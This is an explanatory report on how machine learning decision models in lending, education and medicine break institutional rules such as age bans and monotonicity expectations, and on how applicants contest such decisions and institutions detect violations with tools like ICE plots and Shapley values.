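# Explaining and contesting machine learning decisions that conflict with institutional rules

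## What is a rule conflict, and what does it mean to contest a decision?

Banks, benefit agencies, insurers, schools and online platforms use machine learning models to help make many of their decisions about people. These models are programs that learn from past cases to predict something about new ones, such as whether a loan applicant will repay a bank or whether a student cheated. The institutions also work under rules, some written by legislators, some set by the institutions themselves, and many unwritten but assumed by nearly everyone. Training a model on past cases does not by itself build any of these rules into it, so its output can lead to a decision that breaks one. A *rule conflict* is a model-based decision that breaks a rule that binds the institution, that the institution has adopted, or that people reasonably expect it to follow.

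### From an applicant to a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives an invented example of someone with a legitimate claim to have a decision revoked. Aisha applies for a mortgage to buy her first house, and her bank's automated system turns her down because the debt-to-income ratio on her file is too high. That ratio is wrong, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a figure, the bank uses a faulty formula, or the data are out of date.

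To see where a refusal like hers can go wrong, it helps to take the decision apart, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, do. What the bank wants to know is whether Aisha will repay. Write $y=1$ if she will and $y=0$ if she won't. Nobody can observe $y$ on the day she applies. What the bank can observe is a set of *features*, measured items about her such as age, salary and existing debts. Given her true features $x$, there is some probability $p(x)$ that a person like her repays, but the bank doesn't know that number either. It estimates it with a model $\hat p$ trained on past borrowers, and it runs the model on the values in its records, $\tilde x$, which may differ from $x$. The result is her score. The bank then compares the score with a *decision threshold* $\tau$:

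$$\text{approve if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau, \text{ otherwise refuse.}$$

Suppose her score is 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, the numbers Stewart (2026) uses as an illustration in *Beyond Explanation*. The bank refuses her. The error may be in the file, as in Aisha's case, or in the model, which can misjudge people whose files are accurate. But suppose the file and the model are both correct, and 0.73 is the true probability that she would repay. Then the bank turns away every applicant like her, although about 73 in 100 of them would repay.

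The bank accepted those losses when it chose 0.80. Philosophers of science call this accepting an inductive risk, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an ethical decision that data cannot settle. They therefore call a decision *normatively* correct if it matches the unobserved fact $y$, and *epistemically* correct if it matches the decision that the true probability and the chosen threshold would yield. Refusing the 73 people who would have repaid is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

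### Three kinds of rule

A rule such as "age may not count" comes to a bank as law or written policy. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating on the basis of sex, race, color, religion, national origin, marital status, age (provided the applicant has the capacity to contract), receipt of public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights (Federal Register, 2011).

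Testing a credit model against a flat ban on age would, however, get the American rule slightly wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) generally prohibits creditors from considering age, but it lets them use age as a predictive variable in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. When people judge the application instead, a creditor may not base the decision on age and may consider it only in evaluating other elements of creditworthiness, according to the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator. A bank can still adopt the flat ban as its own policy. The same decision might then comply with the statute but break the policy, so anyone looking for a conflict has to know which of the two texts to apply.

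Unlike a law, a principle such as "lend to those who will repay" doesn't need a legislator to write it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a principle "ethical", meaning only that the decision maker commits to it, whether or not it is morally justified. Another example is a school's aim to fail students who cheated. A bank that refuses someone who would have repaid has failed to meet its own aim, and the person can object on that ground without citing any law. This matters because, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, most disputes over such decisions never reach a court and end in negotiation between the person and the institution. But this kind of objection doesn't work against bad aims, so a student who thinks schools shouldn't penalize the use of generative AI in exams needs a different argument.

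Other rules are ordinary expectations, such as "a higher income should not hurt". This is a *monotonicity rule*, meaning that raising a given feature, with all else equal, must never make the outcome worse. For features like the size of the loan requested, the direction is reversed, so raising the feature must never make the outcome better. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example of a model that breaks this second kind of rule. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a public German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The tree refused one applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but approved her when the request was raised to 1,382 and nothing else was changed.

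This example shows that such conflicts can occur, but it doesn't show how often they occur in models that a bank would really use. The three picked the most striking case among all the rejected applicants. They had also let the tree grow without limit, to a depth of 16 questions, as a deliberate example of overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. The tree classified 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everybody would have scored about 70%, since 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks.

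Expectations used as rules can also be mistaken. Higher income usually improves creditworthiness, but exceptionally high incomes may come with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow, so a model that lowers the score at the very top may be right. A surprising response to income is therefore only a reason to look more closely. A breach of the statute, such as using age or sex, is wrong in itself, even if these predict repayment accurately.

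### Models that people can read, and accounts of models that they can't

A *feature interaction* exists when the effect of one feature on a model's output depends on the value of another. For example, a higher income might raise the score of an applicant who has held her job for ten years but lower the score of one who started last month. Interactions are a main way that models come to break rules. They also make models harder to explain, and *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2020) lists them among the properties that make a model's internal logic hard to assess.

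An *interpretable model* is one whose whole calculation a person can read and check. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, is usually easy to follow, and so is a shallow decision tree. Neural networks are not, and neither are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models. Mulligan and colleagues write that even experts must infer the reasoning of these models from the relation between inputs and outputs. A model's size also matters, because a list of 500 features hardly explains anything.

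Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a shallow tree on the German data, with at most three questions on any path. It was 73% accurate, better than the deep tree. It refused one applicant based on two conditions, one on the status of her checking account and the other a loan duration above 31.5 months. Anyone can verify that she met both, but in the data she is a good credit risk. Being able to read a model lets a person check what it computes, but that isn't enough to show that its decision about an applicant is correct.

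When nobody can read a model, a separate method can produce a *post-hoc explanation* of its output after the fact. The most important kind here is the *counterfactual explanation*, which states which changed inputs would have led the model to a different decision, for example, "The bank would have approved your loan if your income were $5,000 higher." An algorithm searches for an altered version of the applicant's data that reverses the decision while staying as close as possible to the original. The search runs the model many times but doesn't need to inspect its internals. Such a search found the applicant with the 1,344 request. It changed one feature at a time, tried the values that occur in the dataset, and kept the nearest change that reversed the decision. It is much less clear what a counterfactual explanation proves about the decision than how to generate one.

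### Justification, recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote distinguish three reasons people ask for explanations. One is *justification*, which concerns whether an institution should be using the model at all. It covers all applicants, and the evidence for it is the model's track record and checks on matters such as fairness and legitimacy. Experts produce that evidence, and the developers and the institution bear the burden of proof. This doesn't tell Aisha much, because even if the bank can show that its model is right 95% of the time, she still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%.

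*Recourse* means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview, so she finds one. She accepts the past decision as valid and trusts the advice to reflect how the model works. Huang and Grote describe this setting as cooperative. Recourse is valuable because people can plan their lives only if they know roughly what institutions will reward.

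*Contestation* means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for it to be reviewed or reversed. An applicant contests a bank's refusal when she would have repaid the loan all along ($y=1$), so nothing about her needs to change. In recourse, by contrast, she would not have repaid ($y=0$), so she has to improve her finances so that the bank approves her and she repays.

The standard advice to Aisha might be that the bank would have approved her with $5,000 more income. She might spend a year earning it and then get her mortgage, but she would have spent that year fixing a problem she never had, and the wrong ratio would still be in her file. If the bank instead told her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below some figure, the advice would be useless, but it would reveal the error because her true ratio is already below that figure. She would see this only if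 the bank happened to report that feature, and Huang and Grote point out that nothing guarantees it will. They think it simpler for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

An explanation can also help someone contest a decision without helping her get a better one next time. "You would have qualified if you were ten years younger" doesn't help an applicant plan her next application, but it may be the best evidence she could have that the bank broke a rule on age. Recourse depends on features a person can change, and the features that expose discrimination tend to be ones she can't, such as race, sex or age. Huang and Grote conclude that no one should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

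Stewart draws a similar distinction from the legal side, between the questions "Why this decision?" and "Was it correct?" An applicant who is told that she has insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio has an answer to the first question. But she still cannot verify the data, test whether a different figure would have changed the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart argues that besides evidence, a challenge needs a forum that will hear it, standards by which the forum decides, and a remedy if the person wins.

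The two philosophical papers disagree about whether the bank is Aisha's opponent. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial because an institution that admits an error risks lost trust and legal liability, so it may have reason to hide the error. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a case in which interests align, since a bank that wants good borrowers should be glad to learn that it has rejected one, but they concede that many real settings are not like this. Whether interests align probably depends on the kind of rule, because a bank loses little by admitting that it misjudged one borrower but may lose a great deal by admitting that its model marks down elderly applicants.

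### How wide a notion, and how much evidence

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" to also cover review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. The information can be something other than an explanation, such as a statement of how uncertain the model was in that person's case. They assume full automation for simplicity, because a human who made the final decision could misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one, and the person contesting the decision would have to understand that step too.

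Huang and Grote contrast this narrow notion of contestation with the much wider one used by Alfrink and colleagues, who have built a design framework for whole systems around it. In that wider notion, contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust automated decisions by keeping human intervention possible. Mulligan and colleagues also use a wider notion, which includes the professionals who use a model and who, in their view, should be able to question and reshape it as they work. Huang and Grote prefer the narrow notion because the information that justifies a model for a population may be quite different from what helps one person with one decision. From here on, this report uses "contestation" in the narrow sense unless stated otherwise.

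Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering standard*, evidence sufficient to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, evidence sufficient to reverse the decision. How much evidence each requires depends on the law or practice in question. If Aisha produces payslips and loan statements that contradict the ratio on her file, she has shown a serious possibility of error, which should trigger a review. But the evidence may not be enough to reverse the refusal. The bank corrects the ratio and reruns the model. If her score rises from 0.73 to 0.78, the refusal stands because the score is still below 0.80. If it rises to 0.84, the bank has no remaining grounds to refuse her.

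The two standards also make it hard to compare claims that a method "supports contestation". Huang and Grote require only that the evidence trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would warrant reversal. A method can therefore fail the second test and still give an applicant enough evidence to get her file reopened.

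## How does a learned model come to break a rule?

When an applicant's file is accurate and the decision still breaks a rule, the cause is usually a pattern that the model learned from past cases, not one that someone programmed. The pattern may come from too little data, from a fact missing from the records, or from *labels* (the recorded outcomes or judgments that a model learns to predict) that don't mean what the institution thinks they mean. It may also be a real regularity that whoever made the rule didn't foresee, in which case the rule may need changing.

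### A violation that averages hide

Take an invented lender that scores applicants on two yes-or-no features. $J$ is 1 for people who have held their job for a long time and 0 for everyone else. $S$ is 1 for people whose work is seasonal and 0 for everyone else. After training, the model computes

$$\text{score} = 0.4 + 0.3J + 0.1S - 0.5JS,$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0.45. The last term is a feature interaction, because it is zero unless both features are 1. The lender has also adopted a monotonicity rule, which is that longer job tenure must never make the outcome worse, all else equal.

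Two yes-or-no features allow four kinds of applicant:

| | Short tenure ($J=0$) | Long tenure ($J=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Year-round work ($S=0$) | 0.4, refuse | 0.7, approve |
| Seasonal work ($S=1$) | 0.5, approve | 0.3, refuse |

Long tenure adds 0.3 to the score of people with year-round work, which turns a refusal into an approval. It subtracts 0.2 for seasonal workers and turns an approval into a refusal, so a ski instructor in her first winter gets the loan, while a colleague who has come back to the same resort for ten winters doesn't.

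Now suppose that 10% of applicants are seasonal workers, in the short-tenure and long-tenure groups alike. The average effect of long tenure on the score is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times (-0.2) = +0.25.$$

An employee who checks how tenure affects scores on average will see +0.25 and conclude that the model follows the policy. Counting decisions would suggest the same, because if 100 typical short-tenure applicants had long tenure instead, 90 would go from refusal to approval and 10 from approval to refusal. The average effect would be negative only if more than 60% of applicants were seasonal. Reading the coefficients one at a time is also misleading, because tenure and seasonal work both have positive coefficients, but an applicant with long tenure and seasonal work gets the lowest of the four scores.

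The rule itself has no average in it. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write it for a model $f$, a feature $z$ that the rule concerns, and all the other features $x$:

$$f(x, z+\delta) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } x, \text{ every } z \text{ and every } \delta > 0.$$

"Every $x$" includes the seasonal workers, so the bottom row of the table is enough to break the rule. Wang and Gupta also prove that a model can give two groups the same average score, a common test of statistical fairness, and still contain monotonicity violations of any size.

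A table of every combination of feature values is easy to write out for two yes-or-no features, but for 20 it would have 1,048,576 cells. For this reason, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, trace the difficulty of interpreting complex models to interactions between features. In a linear model, a reader knows which way the output moves when one feature rises, whereas in a nonlinear model the direction can depend on the values of all the others. Because features can interact, someone who checks age and sex separately can miss discrimination against, say, older women.

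### Thin data

A decision tree models an interaction when it splits on seasonal work and then, further down, on tenure. It estimates the effect of tenure separately in each branch, using only the past cases in that branch. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, half of them with long tenure. The seasonal branch then holds 100 people, 50 with long tenure and 50 with short. If 15 of these long-tenure borrowers and 25 of these short-tenure borrowers repaid, the tree learns repayment rates of 0.3 and 0.5, which are the scores in the bottom row of the table.

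That gap could be due to chance. Even if tenure made no difference to whether seasonal workers repay, a gap this wide in this direction would appear in about one sample in fifty. That would be decent evidence if we had looked at only one pair of features, but a dataset with 46 features contains 1,035 pairs. If each pair involved groups this small, chance alone would produce about twenty such reversals, and a flexible learning method that searches all the pairs will find some of these reversals.

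Wang and Gupta showed the problem in data on real people. They trained models on 19,064 students from a dataset of 27,234 American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. The models had only two inputs, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) score. The researchers then considered a school that used the prediction to guide admissions or scholarships. Most people would expect such a school never to penalize an applicant for better grades or a better test score.

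A standard two-layer neural network broke that rule. Among students with an LSAT score of 15 on the dataset's scale, it rated a GPA of 2.7 above a GPA of 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above a score of 15. Gradient boosted trees also penalized some students for doing better. This type of model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.

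Some combinations of grades and test scores have very few students, even though the dataset has nearly 20,000 records and only two inputs, because the records cluster. Wang and Gupta think the models may have overfitted where data is sparse. Training optimizes a model's fit over all the records together, so a region with a handful of students hardly affects the total, and the model can take almost any shape there without fitting much worse overall. That shape still determines the score of any applicant who falls in the region.

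A school choosing between the models on accuracy alone would have had no reason to notice the violations. Wang and Gupta trained a further model that adds up one curve for the GPA and one for the LSAT score, and they constrained both curves never to fall. This constrained model classified 94.97% of the test students correctly, against 94.89% for the neural network and 94.80% for the boosted trees. The test set held about 5,400 students, so the constrained model classified only about four more correctly than the network did. That difference is far too small to show that the constrained model predicts better, but on this dataset a school could have had the rule without any visible loss of accuracy.

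Wang and Gupta also trained the additive model without the constraint, and it too penalized some students for a higher GPA. An additive model has no interactions, so the dip in its GPA curve affects every student with those grades, whatever their LSAT score. A model can therefore break a monotonicity rule without interactions, although interactions make violations harder to find because a violation may appear only for some values of the other features.

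A similar dip appeared in an unconstrained additive model built using records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. The model predicted a lower risk of default for people five to six months overdue than for people two to three months overdue. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind on their bills, so the default rates in that group were very noisy, and the model copied the noise. If a bank had used the model for credit scoring, some customers could have raised their scores by continuing not to pay.

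These experiments are several years old and used small models, though boosted trees are still in use. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, started from the premise that complex models can violate basic economic intuition, and tested three popular boosting libraries on five public credit datasets. The overgrown tree trained on the German data is little guide to the models that lenders now consider, which include foundation models for tabular data. Developers train these models in advance on large and varied collections of data, then apply them to a new table, such as a bank's past borrowers. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares how well such models predict credit risk. This pretraining doesn't build a particular bank's policy into a model, so the bank has no reason to assume that the model complies with it. But the bank can't work out how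 often such a model would fail to comply from either the law-school study or a good accuracy score.

### A fact that the records leave out

More data would not have helped in the best-known case of a model learning a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

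The pattern was in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had data on patients' asthma and survival, but not on their treatment.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Suppose that 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that 30% of the others die. The death rate on record is

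$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%.$$

In the project's data, about 11% of all patients died, compared with 7.5% of asthmatics. A model trained on these records would correctly learn that asthmatics die less often than average under the hospitals' usual care. If a hospital then relied on the model and sent asthmatics home, their death rate would rise towards 30%.

This effect comes from an omitted treatment, not a feature interaction. The effect of asthma on the score did not depend on any other feature in the model. Logistic regression learned the same effect, as a negative weight on asthma.

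Testing the model on new patients wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since those patients came from hospitals that treated asthmatics the same way. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the data on 14,199 patients and used an additive model that also includes a few pairwise interactions. It scored better than logistic regression and the other methods they compared it with, and it had learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lower risk. They suspect that treatment explains the last two results as well, because such patients may get care earlier or get more of it.

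The neural networks in the original project were more accurate than anything else the researchers tried, but they chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew how to remove the asthma problem from a network, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they worried about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned, without anyone knowing, to recommend sending them home.

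An omitted fact can produce odd results even when the data are clean and no treatment is involved. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. Students with a 2.7 would then include all of that university's best, and as a group they might pass the bar more often than students with a 2.9 from elsewhere. A model given the GPA but not the university would correctly predict this and would penalize a student for having a 2.9 instead of a 2.7.

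### Labels that answer a different question

The outcomes discussed so far have been facts, such as a death or a default. When an institution wants a model to detect rule violations, people have to supply the labels, and those labels depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

Suppose a school wants a model to enforce a dress code that forbids short skirts. The school could get labels by showing people photographs, asking whether the skirt is short, and counting each yes as a violation. It could also show them the dress code and ask whether the outfit violates it. Logically, the two methods should produce the same labels, because the code restricts only skirt length.

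Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people's factual descriptions of an item agree with their judgments of whether it breaks a rule. They wrote four fictional codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each code forbade three things. The meal code, for example, excluded meals with high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruits and vegetables. For each code the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labeled each one under each condition. In the *descriptive* condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any feature marked present as a violation. In the *normative* condition, people read the rule, said whether the item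 violated it, and then gave their reasons. The study had 3,373 participants, and nobody worked under more than one condition for the same code.

The share of labelers whose answers implied a violation was higher in the descriptive condition, where they only described the items. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals on which the describers disagreed, the figure was 63%.

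The gap remained even when the researchers told describers what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. They ran this further condition to test whether describers had simply lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means one thing at a party and another in an office. The gap also remained whether people gave their verdict before or after the reasons, and whether the question was about violating the code or complying with it.

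Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on the descriptive labels and another on the normative labels, and tested both against the judgments of people who had applied the rule. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people applying the rule had found none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from randomly corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

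The researchers' explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Calling a borderline skirt short is at worst inaccurate, but calling it a violation may get a student into trouble. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

It is uncertain how well these numbers apply to real enforcement. The codes were fictional, the labelers all came from one crowdsourcing website, and the researchers picked items in which a forbidden feature could arguably be present, so close calls were probably more common than in real life. The researchers suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice, and their examples include systems that proctor online exams and detect toxic comments, but companies disclose too little about their labels for anyone to confirm this. The error should concern students and forum users because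 it makes a model trained this way stricter than the people it replaces.

### Readable and still strange

A learned model can break a rule even when people can read the model. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that critics of machine learning have conflated two complaints. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can practically inspect them. It is *nonintuitive* when people can see the statistical relationship it relies on but can't sensibly explain why that relationship holds.

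A model is inscrutable if a person can't work out in her head what it would do with a given input. Selbst and Barocas name four properties that make this easier: the output changes at a steady rate as an input rises, it keeps moving in the same direction, it doesn't jump, and there are few inputs. A person can easily work out what the lender's model with its four scores would do, even though its interaction breaks the second condition, but she can't do this for a network with dozens of inputs.

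Selbst and Barocas illustrate nonintuitive models with an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers know which style of shoe to advertise to a person from the fruit she eats most often at breakfast. The rule is clear, but we don't know why it works, so we can't judge whether it is a sound basis for a decision. They argue that restricting models to causal relationships wouldn't solve this, since the causes of human behavior can be just as strange as the correlations.

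The distinction explains why the asthma rule was easy to catch. It was a single readable line that contradicted what doctors knew, and it made sense once somebody remembered intensive care. Selbst and Barocas reserve "nonintuitive" for harder cases, where people have no expectation for the pattern to contradict. If the rule had been that patients admitted on Tuesdays have a lower risk, the doctors could have read it just as easily but would not have known whether to delete it.

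They conclude that reading a model is necessary for judging it but not sufficient. A description of the rules answers the complaint about inscrutability. Answering the other complaint requires explaining why the rules are what they are, which usually means looking at how the developers built the model and where the data came from. For example, the lender's formula shows exactly what happens to a seasonal worker with long tenure, but not whether the $-0.5$ reflects chance, an omitted fact, bad labels or the truth.

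### Should the model or the rule give way?

If the $-0.5$ is an accident of 100 seasonal borrowers, the lender should correct the model to follow the rule, and loses nothing real by doing so. But it is hard to know whether it is an accident. One test is to retrain the model on a different sample, which Caruana and colleagues suggest for a puzzling jump in their own model's predicted risk at age 86. They also found a drop in predicted risk above age 100. They attributed it to mild overfitting, because very few of their patients were older than 95 and the range of uncertainty was wide enough to be consistent with no drop, though they mention that people who live that long may be unusually robust.

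Another test is to impose the rule and measure how much worse the model predicts. Koklev measured this as the relative loss in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. On large credit datasets the loss was typically below 0.2%, often indistinguishable from zero, while on smaller datasets with many constrained features it was around 2 to 3%. A loss near zero suggests that the forbidden patterns would do little to help predict new cases. But the loss is again an average. If long-tenure seasonal workers were 5% of a lender's customers, a constraint that left the overall AUC unchanged could still make the predictions for them worse.

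This test also assumes that the labels in the test data are correct. Wang and Gupta describe a toy model that uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly a recruiter will rate their résumé. The recruiters in the training data discriminated against older candidates, so the model predicts lower ratings for people with a lot of experience. If the test data come from the same recruiters, forbidding that pattern will lower the measured accuracy. That loss would not justify keeping the pattern, because the labels are wrong.

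When a model breaks a rule because its data omit a fact, whether the rule should override the model depends on how the institution will use the prediction. Caruana (2022), in the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurance, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally get, and 7.5% in the invented example is the right answer. A hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what happens without it. The hospital should therefore follow the rule over the model, while the insurer may face no conflict.

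Lenders can face the same problem. Suppose the bank used to let first-season workers skip payments in the off-season, and this is why they defaulted less often than the veterans. If the bank has since dropped the scheme, their score of 0.5 is based on a kind of loan it no longer offers. The bank should then correct the model and can leave the tenure rule as it is.

It is harder to say which verdicts are correct in the labeling experiments. If the correct verdict is the one people reach when they apply the rule, then a model trained on descriptions is wrong. But a strict headmaster could reply that the dress code forbids short skirts, the describers said the skirt was short, and the lenient judges got it wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct when the facts are ambiguous. They point out that courts don't usually make juries report the facts before the verdict,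 so judging holistically is at least not an obvious mistake. A school may decide to enforce its dress code more strictly, but it shouldn't do so by accident, as it would if it replaced lenient teachers with a model trained on descriptions and in effect tightened the code without telling anyone.

Sometimes a model breaks a rule because it has learned a real pattern that the rule is too simple to capture. Most people expect the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise with age, and in Caruana and colleagues' data it does for patients without cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest adults have the highest risk, probably because they have childhood cancers that treatment failed to cure. Because this feature interaction is real, a hospital that forced the model to raise risk with age for everyone would underestimate the danger to its young cancer patients, so it should not enforce the rule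 here.

The very high incomes that may come with irregular earnings are a less clear exception to the rule that a higher income never hurts, because "all else equal" covers only the model's inputs. A lender that records how much a person's earnings vary can let the model penalize that variation, and may then be able to keep the rule. Wang and Gupta note that the constraint takes the list of features as given, so it makes sense to check whether a better list would remove the conflict before giving up the rule.

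An institution has this freedom only with its own policies and ordinary expectations. If a statute imposed the tenure rule, the lender would have to obey it even if long-tenure seasonal workers did default more often.

A law can also require a model to go against the general expectation that similar cases deserve similar treatment. Where the law sets the age of adulthood at 18, a model of criminal penalties should treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old very differently for the same act. The jump might look like an error, but smoothing it out would create a conflict with the law. Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. The jump in pneumonia risk at 86 may be one of them, since doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without being aware of it. If that were the cause, the hospital would have to change how it treats those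 patients, rather than correct the model or the rule.

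## Can an institution find or prevent the conflict before the model is used?

An institution can inspect a trained model for patterns that break a rule, or it can restrict the training so that the model cannot learn them. Inspection works on any model the institution can run, including one it bought. But a monotonicity rule concerns the direction of an effect for every applicant, and several standard inspection tools measure other things, such as an average effect or the strength of an interaction.

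### What the inspection tools reveal

The invented lender's model is a good test case because we already know how it breaks the rule. Long job tenure raises the scores of year-round workers by 0.3 and lowers the scores of seasonal workers by 0.2. As before, 10% of applicants are seasonal workers. Suppose also that half of each group has long tenure.

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for tenure, an analyst gives every applicant in the data short tenure, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the scores, then repeats this with long tenure. For a feature $z$ set to the value $v$, and $N$ applicants whose other features are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the height of the plot is

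$$F_z(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i, v).$$

For the lender's model, the line rises from 0.41 to 0.66, so the plot does not show the violation. Opposite effects can even cancel out. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) trained boosted trees on 1,000 simulated observations in which one feature raised or lowered the outcome depending on the sign of another. The partial dependence plot for the first feature suggested that it hardly mattered.

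Goldstein and colleagues instead propose the *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot, which draws one line per applicant without averaging. For every 100 of the lender's applicants, 90 lines rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and 10 fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The plot shows the violation, and coloring the lines by type of work shows whom it affects. They found a similar reversal in a model of Boston house prices. The average age of a neighborhood's homes made little difference to the predicted price overall, but the price tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall with age where they had few.

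*VINE* (2019) points out that the lines cover each other in a large dataset. Drawing only a sample of them is likely to miss rare groups. If the model penalizes one applicant in 1,000, a random sample of 100 lines has about a 90% chance of including none of these people. An institution that already knows the rule can have a computer check every line for a fall instead of plotting them. This check still leaves out people who might apply but aren't in the data, even though the rule covers them too.

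Someone who doesn't know which features to suspect can start with the *H-statistic*, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, use to measure how strongly two features interact:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})}.$$

Here $F_j$ and $F_k$ are the partial dependence of the output on each feature, $F_{jk}$ is its partial dependence on both together, and all three are shifted to average zero. The numerator measures what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. If the features don't interact, nothing remains and the statistic is zero.

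For tenure and seasonal work, $H^2$ is 0.24, which shows that the two interact but not that anything is wrong. A model that obeys the rule can have the same $H^2$. For example, a second model could give year-round workers 0.5 with short tenure and 0.7 with long tenure, and give seasonal workers 0.1 and 0.8. Long tenure helps everyone under this model, but its $H^2$ is also 0.24 because the formula squares the differences, which removes their direction. The formula also averages over applicants. If only 1% of the lender's applicants were seasonal workers, the original model's $H^2$ would drop to 0.03, although each seasonal worker would lose as much as before.

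Part of the value may also be an artifact. Models pick up some interactions by chance, so Friedman and Popescu retrain on artificial data that contain no interactions and use the results as a baseline. They also warn that when features are highly correlated, a model may represent the effect of one feature as an interaction with another. This is a serious problem for a scientist studying how the world works, but it matters less to a lender checking for rule conflicts, because a spurious interaction still affects which applicants the model refuses.

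*Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, explain a person's score by taking its difference from the average score and dividing that difference among the person's features. The lender's average score is 0.535, and a seasonal worker with long tenure gets 0.3, a difference of −0.235. Seasonal work accounts for −0.2475 of this and long tenure for +0.0125. An explanation based on these values would list her long tenure as very slightly in her favor, even though the lender would have approved her if her tenure had been short.

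*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extends the method to *Shapley interaction values*, which separate what two features do together from what each does alone. With only two features, the interaction is the person's score, minus the expected score given only her tenure, minus the expected score given only her type of work, plus the overall average:

$$0.3 - 0.66 - 0.40 + 0.535 = -0.225.$$

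This leaves tenure with a main effect of +0.125. Adding the whole interaction gives −0.1, and the negative sign shows that the model violates the rule. But the method conventionally assigns half the interaction to each feature, and an analyst who adds only tenure's half will be back at +0.0125. With more than two features, the calculation averages over every set of other features that could already be known. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) computes interaction values for groups of features of any size in tree-based models, which would help if the lender's model penalized long tenure only for seasonal workers who also rent.

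*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) automates the comparison of signs. The method measures a feature's effect when an analyst transplants it into other people's records and compares it with the effect in the person's own record. It then gives the feature one of six labels, including "reversed" if the effect changes direction. By these definitions, tenure has an effect of +0.125 in other people's records and −0.1 in the seasonal worker's, so it would be labeled "reversed". In tests on models trained on data with a known structure, the labels matched that structure in 95% of cases. On eight real datasets, about half of the pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley values received different labels, so the labels add information. They are still only a reason to investigate further, because if a model lowered everyone's score for long tenure, it would break the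 rule for every applicant but tenure would never be labeled "reversed".

### Models that keep their interactions in view

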